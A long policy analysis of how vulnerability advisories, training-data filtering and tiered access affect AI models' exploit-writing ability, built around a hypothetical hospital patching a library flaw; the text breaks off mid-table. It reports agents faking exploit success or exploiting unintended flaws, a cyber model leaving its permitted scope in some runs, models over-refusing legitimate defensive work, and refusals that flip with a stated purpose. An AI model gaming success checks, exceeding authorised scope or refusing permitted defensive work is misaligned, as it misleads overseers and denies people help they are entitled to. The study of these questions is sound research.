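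Microsoft's exploitability ratings in the Windows advisories were a poor guide to what Mythos Preview could do. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, but Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those. It also gained full control of the machine through a flaw rated unlikely. The ratings reflect how hard exploitation is for people, so a security team that delayed patches because of them would misjudge the risk.

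In ExploitBench, models before Claude Opus 4.6 could trigger flaws when given the patch but made almost no progress after that, and no other model in the main comparison took over the V8 process even once. A patch or advisory can show a model where the flaw is, but the model needs other skills to get past a browser's defences. Harder targets also cost more to exploit. Each full Windows exploit cost about $2,000, more than 200 times the $8.80 per exploit in 2024, when the targets were mostly small web applications.

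Scores keep changing. LLM Stats gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 0.78 on ExploitBench in June 2026, but that may be an average across the 16 abilities, so it isn't directly comparable with 21 out of 41. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, scores on older tests were so close to the maximum that they didn't show how much better Mythos Preview was than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. ExploitBench and ExploitGym showed the difference.

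### Successes that fail a closer check

All these figures depend on correct judgments of whether an exploit worked, and agents are good at producing exploits that only appear to work. When Ullah and colleagues checked o3's exploits by hand, 13 of 27 were valid, and o3 was the best model they tried. Other models used fake exploits or attacked a simplified imitation of the program that they had built themselves. Some agents installed the newest version of a package, which no longer had the flaw.

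Automatic checks can also be too easy to pass. An early CVE-GENIE checker looked only for the expected error's name in the program's output, so a program could pass by printing that name. Removing the critic agents increased false reproductions by 47%, but the critics also rejected some exploits that worked.

An agent can also succeed by exploiting a different flaw from the one described to it. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview ran unauthorised code on 226 targets, but it used a different flaw on 69 of them. Opus 4.6 did so on 21 of its 36. The researchers counted only the intended flaws in the main score, which is right for measuring whether a model can exploit a particular vulnerability. The other 69 are still break-ins, so they also matter for estimating danger, and the description was of little use in achieving them.

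False successes are a particular problem for measuring uplift. An agent that has read the description knows what a successful attack should look like, so it could fake one more easily than an agent without the description, and a weak checker might then overstate the uplift. Fang and colleagues avoided this by judging every attempt themselves, which is practical for 15 flaws but not for CyberGym's 1,507. CyberGym uses a crash test, which is harder to fake but can reject an agent that has found a different real flaw.

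### Whether newer models still need the text

Advisory text adds little to the attack ability of very weak models, such as GPT-3.5, or very strong ones. It helps most when a model can exploit a flaw it has been told about but can't find the flaw on its own, which was roughly GPT-4's position in 2024.

Some recent models have moved well past that point. Cheng and colleagues tested models on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, without describing the flaws. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts, which were attacked in real life after the models' training data ended. Smart contracts are much smaller than a browser, so there is less code to search. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the OpenAI model found several new zero-days in widely used software and mobile devices, although its overall success rate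 was low. OpenAI's later model Astra has reached the company's "critical" cyber level.

Results on larger programs are less consistent. In *N-Day-Bench* (Clauday, 2026), models search real code for flaws disclosed after their training ended, with no patch or hints, and report what they find. GPT-5.4 scored 83.93% in April 2026, but the test requires only a report, and readers have questioned how accurately it grades those reports. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could find a flaw, trigger it and write a patch, using 920 flaws in programs with a median of more than 600,000 lines of code. The agents were good at patching but still had difficulty finding and triggering the flaws. An advisory that named the flawed part of the program would have saved them much of the search.

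Finding flaws and exploiting them are also separate skills, and a model can improve at one without the other. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 got better at identifying flaws but remained well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. An advisory mainly helps a model find a flaw, so Opus 5 would gain less from one than a model that is good at exploiting flaws but poor at finding them.

Advisory text may make an attack cheaper even when a model doesn't need it. Ullah and colleagues tested CVE-GENIE on one flaw in a Python package under several conditions. With the patch but no advisory, it reproduced the flaw in nine minutes for $0.67. With only the CVE description, it failed once and then succeeded, taking 20 minutes and $4.50 in total. Neither sum would deter someone attacking a single target. The difference could matter to someone working through hundreds of flaws a day, and it would be larger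 in a program with much more code.

Nobody appears to have repeated the simple comparison with one of the strongest models of 2026. The test would need recent flaws, no web access, and separate runs in which the model gets the code alone, the code with the advisory, the code with the patch, and the code with both. The original CyberGym evaluation cost about $3,000 per model, so a developer could afford the experiment, though stronger models that work for longer would cost more.

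The tests so far suggest that the Ferrywren advisory would save a strong model some searching but would rarely determine whether its attack succeeded, because the library's code and patch are public. The text probably matters more for weaker models, which struggle to find a flaw in a large program. It may also matter more for closed-source software, but the Windows experiment did not test that separately.

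## What removing cyber data from training achieves

If withholding the Ferrywren advisory would do little to stop a strong model, a developer could instead try to weaken the model's ability to turn an advisory into an attack. Some of that ability comes from training, and Moonshot has published the most direct evidence on how much a developer can remove. While preparing Kimi K3.1 Pro for release in October 2026, the company trained one version with security material and one without, and gave both the same test.

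### The two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI built K3.1 Pro by training its predecessor, Kimi K3, much further, including with reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of work. According to Maier, nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack. Its hacking ability grew steadily with the general training, so Moonshot removed the security material from both mid-training and reinforcement learning for the release.

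In Moonshot's test of recently disclosed flaws, the agent received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and the programs had their usual defences switched on. The agent had three attempts to make the program run code the agent chose, which is much harder than causing a crash, the measure of success in CyberGym. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives Moonshot's scores for four models.

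| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if the test had 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% | 19 |

The last column is an inference. All four percentages match whole numbers of tasks out of 21, and the only other totals below 200 that fit are multiples of 21, so the test was probably small.

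The version of K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts improved on K3 by 57.2 points and the released version by 47.7, so the released version's improvement was about a sixth smaller. On a test of 21 tasks, that means it gained ten tasks over K3 instead of twelve. The two versions would have failed six tasks between them, and if the cuts had no effect, chance would produce a gap of two or more tasks about two times in three. Chance can't plausibly explain the much larger gap between K3 and either version.

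The cuts may still have had a real effect, and it could be larger than a sixth. A model that solves 19 of 21 tasks is already near the maximum score, so a harder test might show a clearer difference between the two versions. The released model failed 19% of the tasks, twice the other version's 9.5%. Outside researchers can run larger tests on the released model, but only Moonshot has the other version.

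Moonshot cut cyber data from K3.1 Pro's training to avoid extending the frontier of cyber capability, which it judged by closed models. Among open models, the released K3.1 Pro scored just below DeepSeek's on Moonshot's test, and the version without the cuts scored just above it.

It is unclear whether the material Moonshot removed included advisories. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* refers to cyber-related content and vulnerability-research tasks, and The Indian Express to cyber-related data. Neither these reports nor Maier mentions advisories or gives the amount removed. A filter for security content would probably catch a page of CVE records, but it might miss the release notes for Ferrywren 4.2.1, where one line about a security fix could appear among a dozen about calendar formats.

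Moonshot tested removing a broad category of training data that may have included advisories. Removing advisories alone would probably have had a smaller effect, because it would have left in any exploit code, technical write-ups and practice tasks.

The published comparison also covers only exploits. K3.1 Pro is still a strong programmer, scoring 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. But without a score for the other version, nobody outside Moonshot can tell how much removing the data weakened the model at ordinary coding or at defensive work such as patching. Moonshot could easily find out by having both versions write the same programs and counting the flaws in each set.

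### Why most of the skill survived

Filtering the security material out of the training data left about five-sixths of the model's improvement in skill over K3 intact. Either something else in the later training must have helped, or the filter must have missed a lot.

General programming skill is the most obvious candidate. To write an exploit, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how the program behaves with unusual input, write a test, and try again when it fails. Programmers do the same when they track down an ordinary bug. Moonshot kept the coding tasks, and K3.1 Pro had much more practice at long tasks than K3 did.

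The pretraining that the two models share is another possible explanation. K3 may have known a good deal about flaws but been unable to apply that knowledge over a long series of steps, and better training as an agent may have let K3.1 Pro use it.

The filter may also have left some security material in the training data. Public bug records and code reviews often contain detailed reasoning about flaws, as Shephard noted. Much of this reasoning looks like ordinary discussion between programmers, so a filter that searched for security topics could miss it.

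If the filter missed material, a better filter would help. If K3.1 Pro drew on its pretraining, the developer would have to filter the pretraining data as well. If most of the improvement came from general programming skill, neither step would achieve much, and the developer could substantially weaken the model's exploits only by making it a worse programmer.

Studies offer some hope that filtering pretraining data can limit models' dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, models trained on filtered data were harder to teach dangerous biology afterward. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* filtered individual tokens, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and found that filtering was more effective in larger models.

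Neither study dealt with cybersecurity. Medicine and biology depend heavily on facts that a model cannot work out for itself, such as the properties of a particular drug or virus. A model with Ferrywren's source code, however, can often work out the relevant facts by reading the code and running the program.

A direct test would train two models from scratch, one of them without cyber material, and give both the same later training. The biology researchers could do this because their models were small. The same experiment would be less informative for exploits, because models that small write them so poorly that filtering the data would have little ability to remove. For a model the size of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, the experiment would require repeating an enormous pretraining run.

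### Adding the material to a small model

Chen and colleagues, most of whom work at Cisco, added cyber data instead of removing it, fine-tuning a small model, Qwen3-8B, on flaws and exploits. A large improvement would suggest that such data matters and that removing it could matter too.

The test covered 68 flaws that were not in the model's fine-tuning data. Of these, 46 allowed remote code execution, where an attacker runs their own code on someone else's machine. The other 22 were path traversal flaws, which let an attacker reach files outside the folder a program should be using. For each flaw, the model drafted an exploit from the CVE description and related notices, and GPT-5.2 scored the draft out of 26 by comparing it with a published exploit.

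After the model was fine-tuned on more than 4,500 flaws, its score on remote code execution rose from 6.58 to 9.38, while its score on path traversal fell from 13.53 to 10.18. The improvement of more than 42.5% in the paper's summary is for remote code execution alone. The average score, weighted by the number of flaws of each kind, rose from about 8.8 to 9.6, or roughly 9%.

The marks for remote code execution show where the improvement came from.

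| What the judge marked | Points available | Before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aiming precisely at the right flaw | 5 | 0.77 | 1.03 |
| Giving the same result each time | 5 | 1.04 | 1.76 |
| Avoiding damage | 4 | 1.93 | 2.80 |
| Showing clearly whether the exploit worked | 4 | 1.31 | 1.47 |
| Clear attack logic | 3 | 0.90 | 1.18 |
| Guarding against accidental use or misuse | 2 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
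| Quality of the code | 2 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Documentation | 1 | 0.20 | 0.48 |

About two-fifths of the gain came from avoiding damage, documenting the code and guarding against misuse. Professional testers value these, but most attackers don't need them. The model became noticeably better at writing exploits that should give the same result each time, but it barely improved at targeting the right flaw, where it still earned about one point out of five.

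The scores also seem to reflect both skill and willingness to help. GPT-5 got 4.10 for remote code execution, less than the small model before any fine-tuning, while OpenAI's older o3 got 16.96, the best result of all 17 models. GPT-5 had refused most exploit requests in early tests, so its low score is probably due more to reluctance than to lack of ability. Chen and colleagues left rejected answers out of the averages, but cautious, incomplete answers could still have counted.

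One suggested explanation for why the two kinds of flaw responded differently is that path traversal attacks are simple patterns a model can memorise, while remote code execution takes longer chains of reasoning. This doesn't explain why performance on path traversal got worse, because the fine-tuning data included 234 path traversal flaws, and more examples should have helped with a task that rewards memorising. Perhaps the training, most of which concerned other kinds of flaw, pushed the model towards more complicated answers than path traversal needs.

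The study can't separate the effect of advisories from that of exploits. Each training example combined a flaw's CVE description, NVD data and any GitHub advisory with worked reasoning and an exploit adapted from Exploit Database, a public archive. The model may have learned mostly from the exploits. Isolating the effect of the advisories would require fine-tuning one copy of the model on the advisories alone, another on the exploits alone and a third on both.

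If a developer filtered out advisories but kept exploit archives, the training data would still contain the material that most directly teaches a model to attack.

Chen and colleagues conclude that good data may matter as much as model size. Their fine-tuned model scored higher than GPT-4o (7.09) and Llama 4 Maverick (7.36), which has 400 billion parameters. But larger Qwen models did better still without any special training. The version with 30 billion parameters scored 10.44 and the one with 235 billion scored 12.21. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, an earlier relative of K3.1 Pro, scored 14.54. General ability seems to have mattered at least as much as 4,500 worked examples, although large models may also retain more of the security text from pretraining.

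The study also bears on how long the effect of Moonshot's cuts will last once other people can fine-tune K3.1 Pro. Matching the version trained without the cuts would add 9.5 points on Moonshot's test, a small gain for the effort. Someone might go further and train it specifically for attacks, but they could do the same with any other open-weight model. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that even several thousand examples don't guarantee an improvement on every kind of flaw.

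### What a model has learned and what it is given

An attacker who wants to use the Ferrywren notice needs the facts about this particular flaw and the skill to turn them into an attack. A model can get the facts from the notice even if it was trained before the notice came out, as GPT-4's success with newer flaws showed. Removing cyber data from training can therefore weaken only the model's skill.

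Filtering could still limit the misuse of advisories, even though the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did well once they had the right passage. Those biology passages contained the answers, so the models only had to read and repeat them. The Ferrywren notice describes a flaw but contains no exploit, so a model would still have to develop one. A filter that removed the ability to do so would protect the hospital even from an attacker who had the notice.

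Moonshot's test is the closest cybersecurity parallel to this situation, and the filtered model evidently kept most of its ability to turn information about a flaw into a working attack.

Every task came with the hint, so the test does not show how much the hint helped or whether it helped one version more than the other. Moonshot could find out by testing both versions of K3.1 Pro on the same flaws with and without an advisory. If the filtered version fell much further behind without the advisory, the advisory would be replacing some of what the filter had removed. Filtering would then make advisories more useful to attackers, and a developer that filtered its training data would have a stronger reason to restrict exploit requests as well.

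Chen and colleagues' experiments suggest that supplied information helps weak models too. Scores rose substantially when the researchers added NVD data to the CVE description and identifier, and smaller models also improved, though less consistently. Some of the benefit may have arisen because the added detail helped models recall exploits they had already seen, since the reference exploits came from a public archive that could have been in their pretraining data.

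A filtered model would probably still help the hospital with the simplest work. Comparing the team's version of Ferrywren with 4.2.0 and 4.2.1 takes almost no security knowledge, and the notice contains whatever else the model needs. Deciding whether the flaw is urgent is harder, because the team needs to know what "improper input validation" usually leads to, and a model that had read little about past flaws might guess badly. No published experiment compares filtered and unfiltered models on this kind of task.

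### Models that developers run themselves

The best-known cyber safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic, such as trusted access and classifiers, control what people can do with a model after it is trained. OpenAI improved GPT-5.4-Cyber's cyber skills before limiting who could use it, and the Firefox tests showed how much Anthropic's public models can do with the safeguards off.

Controlling use in this way makes sense for a company that runs its own models, because it can give a verified hospital team help that it refuses to everyone else. If the company removed the skill in training, the hospital would lose that help too, unless the company kept a second model with the skill.

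A developer might still try to remove only the ability to exploit flaws, since a model can be good at finding them but poor at exploiting them, as Claude Opus 5 is. Such a model could search the hospital's software for flaws and would be less useful to an attacker, though it would also be worse at testing a patch with an exploit. Training might achieve this, for example by keeping tasks that involve finding and repairing flaws and dropping those that reward a working attack. Moonshot removed the security tasks together, so its result doesn't show whether a more selective cut would work.

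Moonshot had fewer options because it was releasing the weights, and NIST reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting exploit development in government tests. Moonshot could still limit K3.1 Pro's skill mainly during training, and any limit it set there applied to everyone. A hospital that downloads the model to test its Ferrywren patch gets the same exploit-writing ability as an attacker, and both can fine-tune the model.

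## Whether access rules can separate defenders from attackers

A company that keeps its model on its own servers, unlike Moonshot, sees every request, can find out who sent it and can close the accounts of users who misuse the model. But a hospital and an attacker may paste in the same Ferrywren notice and ask for nearly the same thing, so the company needs more than the request itself to tell them apart.

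### The layers around a deployed model

Developers usually combine several limits. They train the model to decline certain requests. Classifiers screen requests and outputs and can block a reply that the model would have given. Account monitoring is slower, because it looks for patterns of use that staff can review. Identity checks connect the account to a real person or company. Some developers also train a separate model that refuses less and give it only to people who have passed the checks. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes one team that writes policies, influences training, tests for harmful outputs, enforces the rules in real time and looks for new kinds of misuse. Determined users can still sometimes get past safeguards like these.

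Daybreak, OpenAI's security programme, now has two tiers of trusted access, Blue and Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models respond to requests for advanced work, such as bypassing a login or building an exploit chain (several exploits used one after another). These figures help show which layer blocks these requests.

| Model | Access | Requests completed |
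|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public, with all safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue, without the outer screening | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Approved users | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the outer screening raised the rate by only half a point, so the refusals trained into GPT-5.6 Sol must have done nearly all the blocking of these requests. OpenAI therefore can't give one customer these abilities by switching off a filter, so it trained a second model. OpenAI wrote the requests itself and counted responses, so the test doesn't measure whether the exploits worked. It also leaves out the routine defensive work that Blue is meant for, so it doesn't show how often Blue would help the hospital with the Ferrywren patch.

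### Judging the request

Irregular, a company that tests the security skills of AI models, has twice proposed ways to decide what a model should do with a request that could come from either side. Irregular's *Navigating Dual-Use*, which dates from 2024, starts from the point that a developer can do more than allow or refuse. It lists five responses:

1. allow the request
2. allow it and monitor the user or the requests
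3. allow it if the user passes some verification, from a phone number to a full identity check
4. refuse it and monitor
5. refuse it

To choose among access rules, a developer would consider how harmful the request is likely to be, how much expertise the answer takes, the user's history, and timing. Irregular strongly suggests requiring verification above some level of complexity. It argues that basic techniques are easy to find elsewhere, while the few people who need expert help mostly work for known organisations that can pass a check.

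That reasoning is weaker now that agents do expert work for non-experts. The hospital's team wants an exploit to test its patch because nobody on the team can write one. The team can still prove that it works for a hospital, so verification remains workable if the developer checks who users are rather than whether they are specialists.

For Ferrywren, a developer following this scheme would probably let anyone get a summary of the advisory. It might also allow a detection rule, perhaps with monitoring. It would require monitoring or verification for a test of the patch, and verification for a working exploit. It would refuse a request to attack a named stranger's system, and would have good reason to watch the account afterwards.

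Irregular's later *Same Request, Different Outcome*, which the UK AI Security Institute partly funded, focuses on how to rate the request itself. In one example, three frontier models refused a request, then complied with another that asked for the same actions but stated a different purpose. Irregular's experts thought those actions had limited defensive value whatever the stated purpose. Campbell and colleagues found the opposite effect among students in the defence contest, who got more refusals when they said they were authorised. In both cases, the models' responses depended on a claim that any user could make.

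Irregular's experts therefore ignored stated intent and rated the technical content of each request as low, moderate or high on five parameters: how much of an attack the model would carry out by complying, how much harm could follow if the user were an attacker, how much expertise the answer contains, how much it would help a defender, and how often honest users make such requests. The Ferrywren requests might score as follows.

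| Request | Share of an attack | Harm if misused | Expertise | Defensive benefit | Frequency among honest users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the advisory | Low | Low | Low | Moderate | High |
| Write a detection rule | Low | Low | Moderate | High | High |
| Write a test for the patch | Moderate | Low to moderate | Moderate | High | Moderate |
| Write a working exploit | High | Moderate to high | Moderate | Moderate | Low |

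Irregular's example of a very restrictive policy permits only requests with low risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. It would allow the summary and the detection rule but block the exploit. Whether it allowed the patch test would depend on a single rating, on which two reasonable experts could disagree. Irregular says a policy this strict would probably block many useful defensive requests. It also sketches a decision tree that uses all five parameters.

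The framework relies on experts to rate requests by hand, so a developer would need to train a classifier on their ratings before it could run automatically. The ratings also cover each prompt alone, without the rest of the conversation or the user's history. A developer could partly fill this gap by combining the framework with the 2024 scheme, using the content to decide how risky an answer is and a verified identity to decide who may have it. A verified identity is harder to fake than a stated purpose.

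### When the patch test is the exploit

The hospital could test its Ferrywren upgrade in at least three ways. The simplest is to check that every program now contains version 4.2.1. This takes no security knowledge, but it shows only that someone installed the update. The team could also give the software a malformed calendar file that the old version accepts and the new one should reject. The most convincing test uses a file that extracts a dummy user's data from the old version but fails against the new one. That file is a working exploit, and it would read real patients' data on any system that hadn't been updated.

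The second test is a reasonable limit, but the team learns less from it. A fix can reject one bad file and still let through a slightly different one, and the team would discover this only by seriously trying to get data out.

Some kinds of flaw also make it easier than others to separate a test from an attack. With a memory error in a browser, a test that crashes the program needs much more work before it can take control of it. In ExploitBench, most models could trigger the V8 flaws but made almost no further progress. A developer could let anyone use its models to write crash tests for such flaws, and limit further help with exploits to verified users. Ferrywren's flaw, like many in web applications, exposes data as soon as someone triggers it, so a good test differs little from an attack. A single rule for all flaws will be too strict for browser memory errors or too loose for flaws like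 Ferrywren's.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic offer

Both companies have responded to this problem with tiers of access. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* described two groups of blocked requests. Anthropic blocked work that was almost purely malicious, such as writing ransomware, for everyone. It also blocked exploiting flaws by default, but users with a defensive purpose could apply for an exemption, and one approval covered all such work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated on 6 October, replaced that single approval with three levels.

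| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Triage, detection rules, malware analysis, incident response, patch validation | Individuals, organisations and governments |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced authorised assessments, controlled vulnerability research | Businesses and enterprises |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, detection rules, triage and validation of flaws | Individuals and organisations on paid plans |
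| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure such as power grids | Organisations |

Anthropic says anyone can use its general models to review code, patch known issues and sort security alerts, and OpenAI lists similar work for standard accounts. The hospital could therefore use either company's models to explain the Ferrywren notice and prepare the upgrade without applying for access. Testing the patch is harder to classify. OpenAI puts "patch validation" in Blue and "exploit validation" in Red, but for Ferrywren the same file would be the best way to do both. Anthropic's division between validating flaws and developing exploits has the same problem.

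The tier also determines which models an approved user can use, and which refuse them less often. As of late November, Blue reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier models, but not on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Those two models refuse less only for organisations with Red. Access to GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's strongest cyber model, requires a further approval on top of Red.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November after rating it "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that the model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. The other 360 were known flaws, the kind that advisories describe. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that the model completed 95% of the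 tasks on the RemoteExploitBench test, while GPT-6 Astra with Blue access refused every one. Teams with Blue access get a model that can validate many patches, but they get no more help with this kind of exploit than the public does.

### What a check on identity can establish

An applicant to Anthropic's lowest tier has to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must also give a legal name, address and registration number. They must use multi-factor authentication and replace their access keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December the tier will no longer accept long-lived keys. OpenAI has required individual Daybreak members to use hardware security keys since 1 September. Many of these conditions are meant to prevent account theft, since a thief would get a model with fewer safeguards.

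These checks are better at establishing who the applicant is than what the applicant will do. OpenAI limits Daybreak to systems that the user owns or has explicit permission to test. Anthropic requires in-house red teams (staff who attack their employer's systems to find weaknesses) to confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, but both companies have to rely partly on the applicant's word.

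With GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also checks whether the model's behaviour matches what the user has authorised. When the agent runs the test itself, OpenAI can see which system the agent is attacking, so it could notice if the agent moved from the hospital's test machine to somebody else's network. It can't see what happens to an exploit that the user saves and runs elsewhere. OpenAI reports that, without extra safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber went outside its permitted scope in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. That is a large improvement, but it doesn't measure whether a dishonest customer would stay within scope.

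The hospital would probably qualify for Defense Access, which Anthropic says suits most operators of critical infrastructure. Red Team Access would be much harder to get. An in-house team must name its leader, prove that the organisation has a security programme, and show professional certifications, public research or a redacted test report, none of which a hospital without specialists has. Anthropic advises organisations that rely on outside testers to let the testing firm apply instead.

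A security firm with separate approval can also use Claude on a customer's behalf, as long as the customer receives only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. OpenAI lets companies such as IBM, CrowdStrike and Cisco build its security models into their products and services, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Hiring a security firm may be the most realistic way for the hospital to get a proper test of its Ferrywren patch. The firm would run the exploit and tell the hospital whether version 4.2.1 blocks it. The attacker would find it much harder to hire such a firm to break into a stranger's hospital. But the hospital would have to pay, and it would have to wait behind the firm's other customers.

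### What honest users pay

The best measured rate of false refusals is still the 12.2% that Campbell and colleagues found in models released in 2024. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes a comparable figure for its current safeguards. OpenAI says its screening can block legitimate defensive work, and some safeguards may remain even after approval for Red. Anthropic warned applicants in July that it expected to turn down some eligible people by mistake, and in its October rules it told members to expect some blocks on permitted work at every tier. Axios reported in August that many defenders were getting high refusal rates across frontier models.

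In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for easy security improvements to a product the engineer was building. Claude Code found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. Anthropic says that patching known issues needs no special approval, so this block seems to have been a mistake under the company's own rules. The engineer also says Claude refuses to help adapt public proof-of-concept code to see whether it works against the product. That refusal is harder to call a mistake, because an attacker would adapt the code in the same way.

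AppSec Santa (2026) describes an investigation of a worm that targets Claude Code. Claude Code declined to discuss how the worm steals access credentials and linked to the verification programme. The site's author then opened the application form.

Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access within two days. Its target for Red Team Access is two weeks, but reviews currently take longer because of high demand. Specialized Access has no target because Anthropic reviews each applicant in depth with the US government. Attackers reached Marimo less than ten hours after its flaw became public, so a hospital that applied on the day of the Ferrywren advisory might still be waiting when the first attacks came. Verification helps in an emergency only if a team applied beforehand, and a team that has never had a request refused may not know to apply.

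The rules also limit how many people can take part. Anthropic allows up to 75 approved users in Red Team Access and 25 in Specialized Access, with no default limit in Defense Access. It excludes the free plan. Everyone enrolled must let Anthropic retain data to watch for misuse, unless their organisation already has an exemption. The engineer who complained about the one-line fix objects to this condition and to handing over a passport. Some defenders will decline to apply for the same reasons, and they would not appear in refusal statistics.

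People who work alone have the fewest options. The volunteer who maintains Ferrywren can apply for Defense Access or Blue but not for the tiers that cover exploit development, even though that volunteer has to write the fix and has as good a reason as anyone to test it with a real exploit. O'Shei, a software developer who teaches in Paris, argues in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (2026) that vetted access protects companies that can afford expensive compliance contracts and leaves independent maintainers exposed to automated discovery tools. O'Shei still considers the restriction a practical response because it gives major vendors a head start. *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, in The Vanguard USA, reports that some researchers say even Blue leaves them at a disadvantage to attackers. It also cites OpenAI's statement that "thousands" of security professionals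 take part in Daybreak.

Researchers in poorer countries probably find it even harder to get access, although there seems to be no count of how many apply or are accepted. A paid subscription, a hardware key and a professional certificate all cost more relative to local salaries. A US government review may also discourage some foreign teams.

Money can solve part of the problem. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers, and OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources. The hospital might well benefit from OpenAI's programme. But credits pay for use and don't change which tier a person can enter.

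### Rules that depend on the advisory

Neither company's programme rules mention an advisory's age. Access depends on the user, the task and the model, and in Anthropic's highest tier also on the target. A rule based on the vulnerability itself would fit industry practice, since the Frontier Model Forum suggests that companies consider refusing specific vulnerability-related queries when their analysis of likely attacks identifies those queries as a risk.

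Irregular suggested in 2024 that a reasonable policy might have models refuse to write exploits for newly published flaws but allow them for older ones, which should already be patched on most systems. The waiting period described earlier works the same way.

A rule restricting only recent advisories would not affect most security research. About 248 new CVE records are added each day, so a 30-day limit would cover roughly 7,400 records at any time, or about 2% of the catalogue. Students could practise on the other 98%, and researchers could study old exploits without proving who they are. The rule would burden defenders working on the newest flaws, who have the least time to spare.

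The model would also need the date the flaw was published. An agent can look this up in a CVE record, but honest users don't always start from one. A programmer comparing Ferrywren 4.2.0 with 4.2.1 may have only the code. The model would then have to treat the flaw as new, which would block harmless work on old bugs, or treat it as old, which would let attackers evade the rule.

An advisory's age is also a rough guide to how many systems remain vulnerable, because a fix to a library like Ferrywren reaches users much more slowly than a browser update does. A developer could use better signals, such as the EPSS score or CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to be using, but it would have to decide whether each signal is a reason to refuse or to help. When a flaw appears on CISA's list, attackers already have a working exploit, so a refusal prevents less harm, and defenders need a test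 more urgently. Copy Fail was on that list within two days of Theori's announcement. Under a 30-day rule, a model would have refused to help defenders build tests for another four weeks, although Theori's script was public.

Developers would do better to use a flaw's age to choose among Irregular's five responses than to treat it as a reason for outright refusal. For the first month after a fix, the model could write exploits only for verified users, and after that for others too, with monitoring. The hospital's team could test its patch on the first day if it already had approval. Under Anthropic's current tiers, that would mean opening some exploit work to Defense Access. The rule would do least for owners who can't update. If the hospital had a scanner that relied on Ferrywren 4.1 and no longer had manufacturer support, the scanner would still be open to attack on day 31, when anyone could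 ask the model for an exploit.

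## Whether attackers or defenders gain more time from a published advisory

For systems that owners can still patch, the value of a waiting period depends on how soon attackers start using a flaw and how soon owners install the update. Several organisations measure these speeds, and their results differ widely because they count different things.

### Counting exploited flaws

The most detailed recent figures come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), monthly CVE disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Google saw attackers use only 0.23% of the year's flaws, but they used 141 in eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

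Google thinks n-days account for most of that growth, and its monthly averages allow a rough check. Zero-days, which Google defines here as flaws attackers use before a public patch exists, rose from about eight a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026. That leaves roughly 31 n-days in 2025, or fewer than three a month, and 53 in the first eight months of 2026, or between six and seven a month. Still, about three-fifths of the flaws attackers used in 2026 were zero-days. A limit on advisory text could rarely have delayed the first attack on those, because the advisory usually comes out with the patch.

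These totals are small. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reports Google's warning that vendors' release schedules or a single busy campaign can shift a month's figure. Disclosure counts, by contrast, are inflated because some organisations assign CVE numbers automatically. The Linux kernel alone accounted for about 5,000 entries between January 2025 and August 2026, and Google saw no zero-day attacks on any of them, according to ilSoftware.it's *L'AI sta raddoppiando le falle software scoperte* (2026).

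VulnCheck, a company that sells data on exploits, counts many more exploited flaws. Its *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports 884 with first evidence of exploitation in 2025, and its *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports another 495 in the first half of 2026.

| | Google | VulnCheck |
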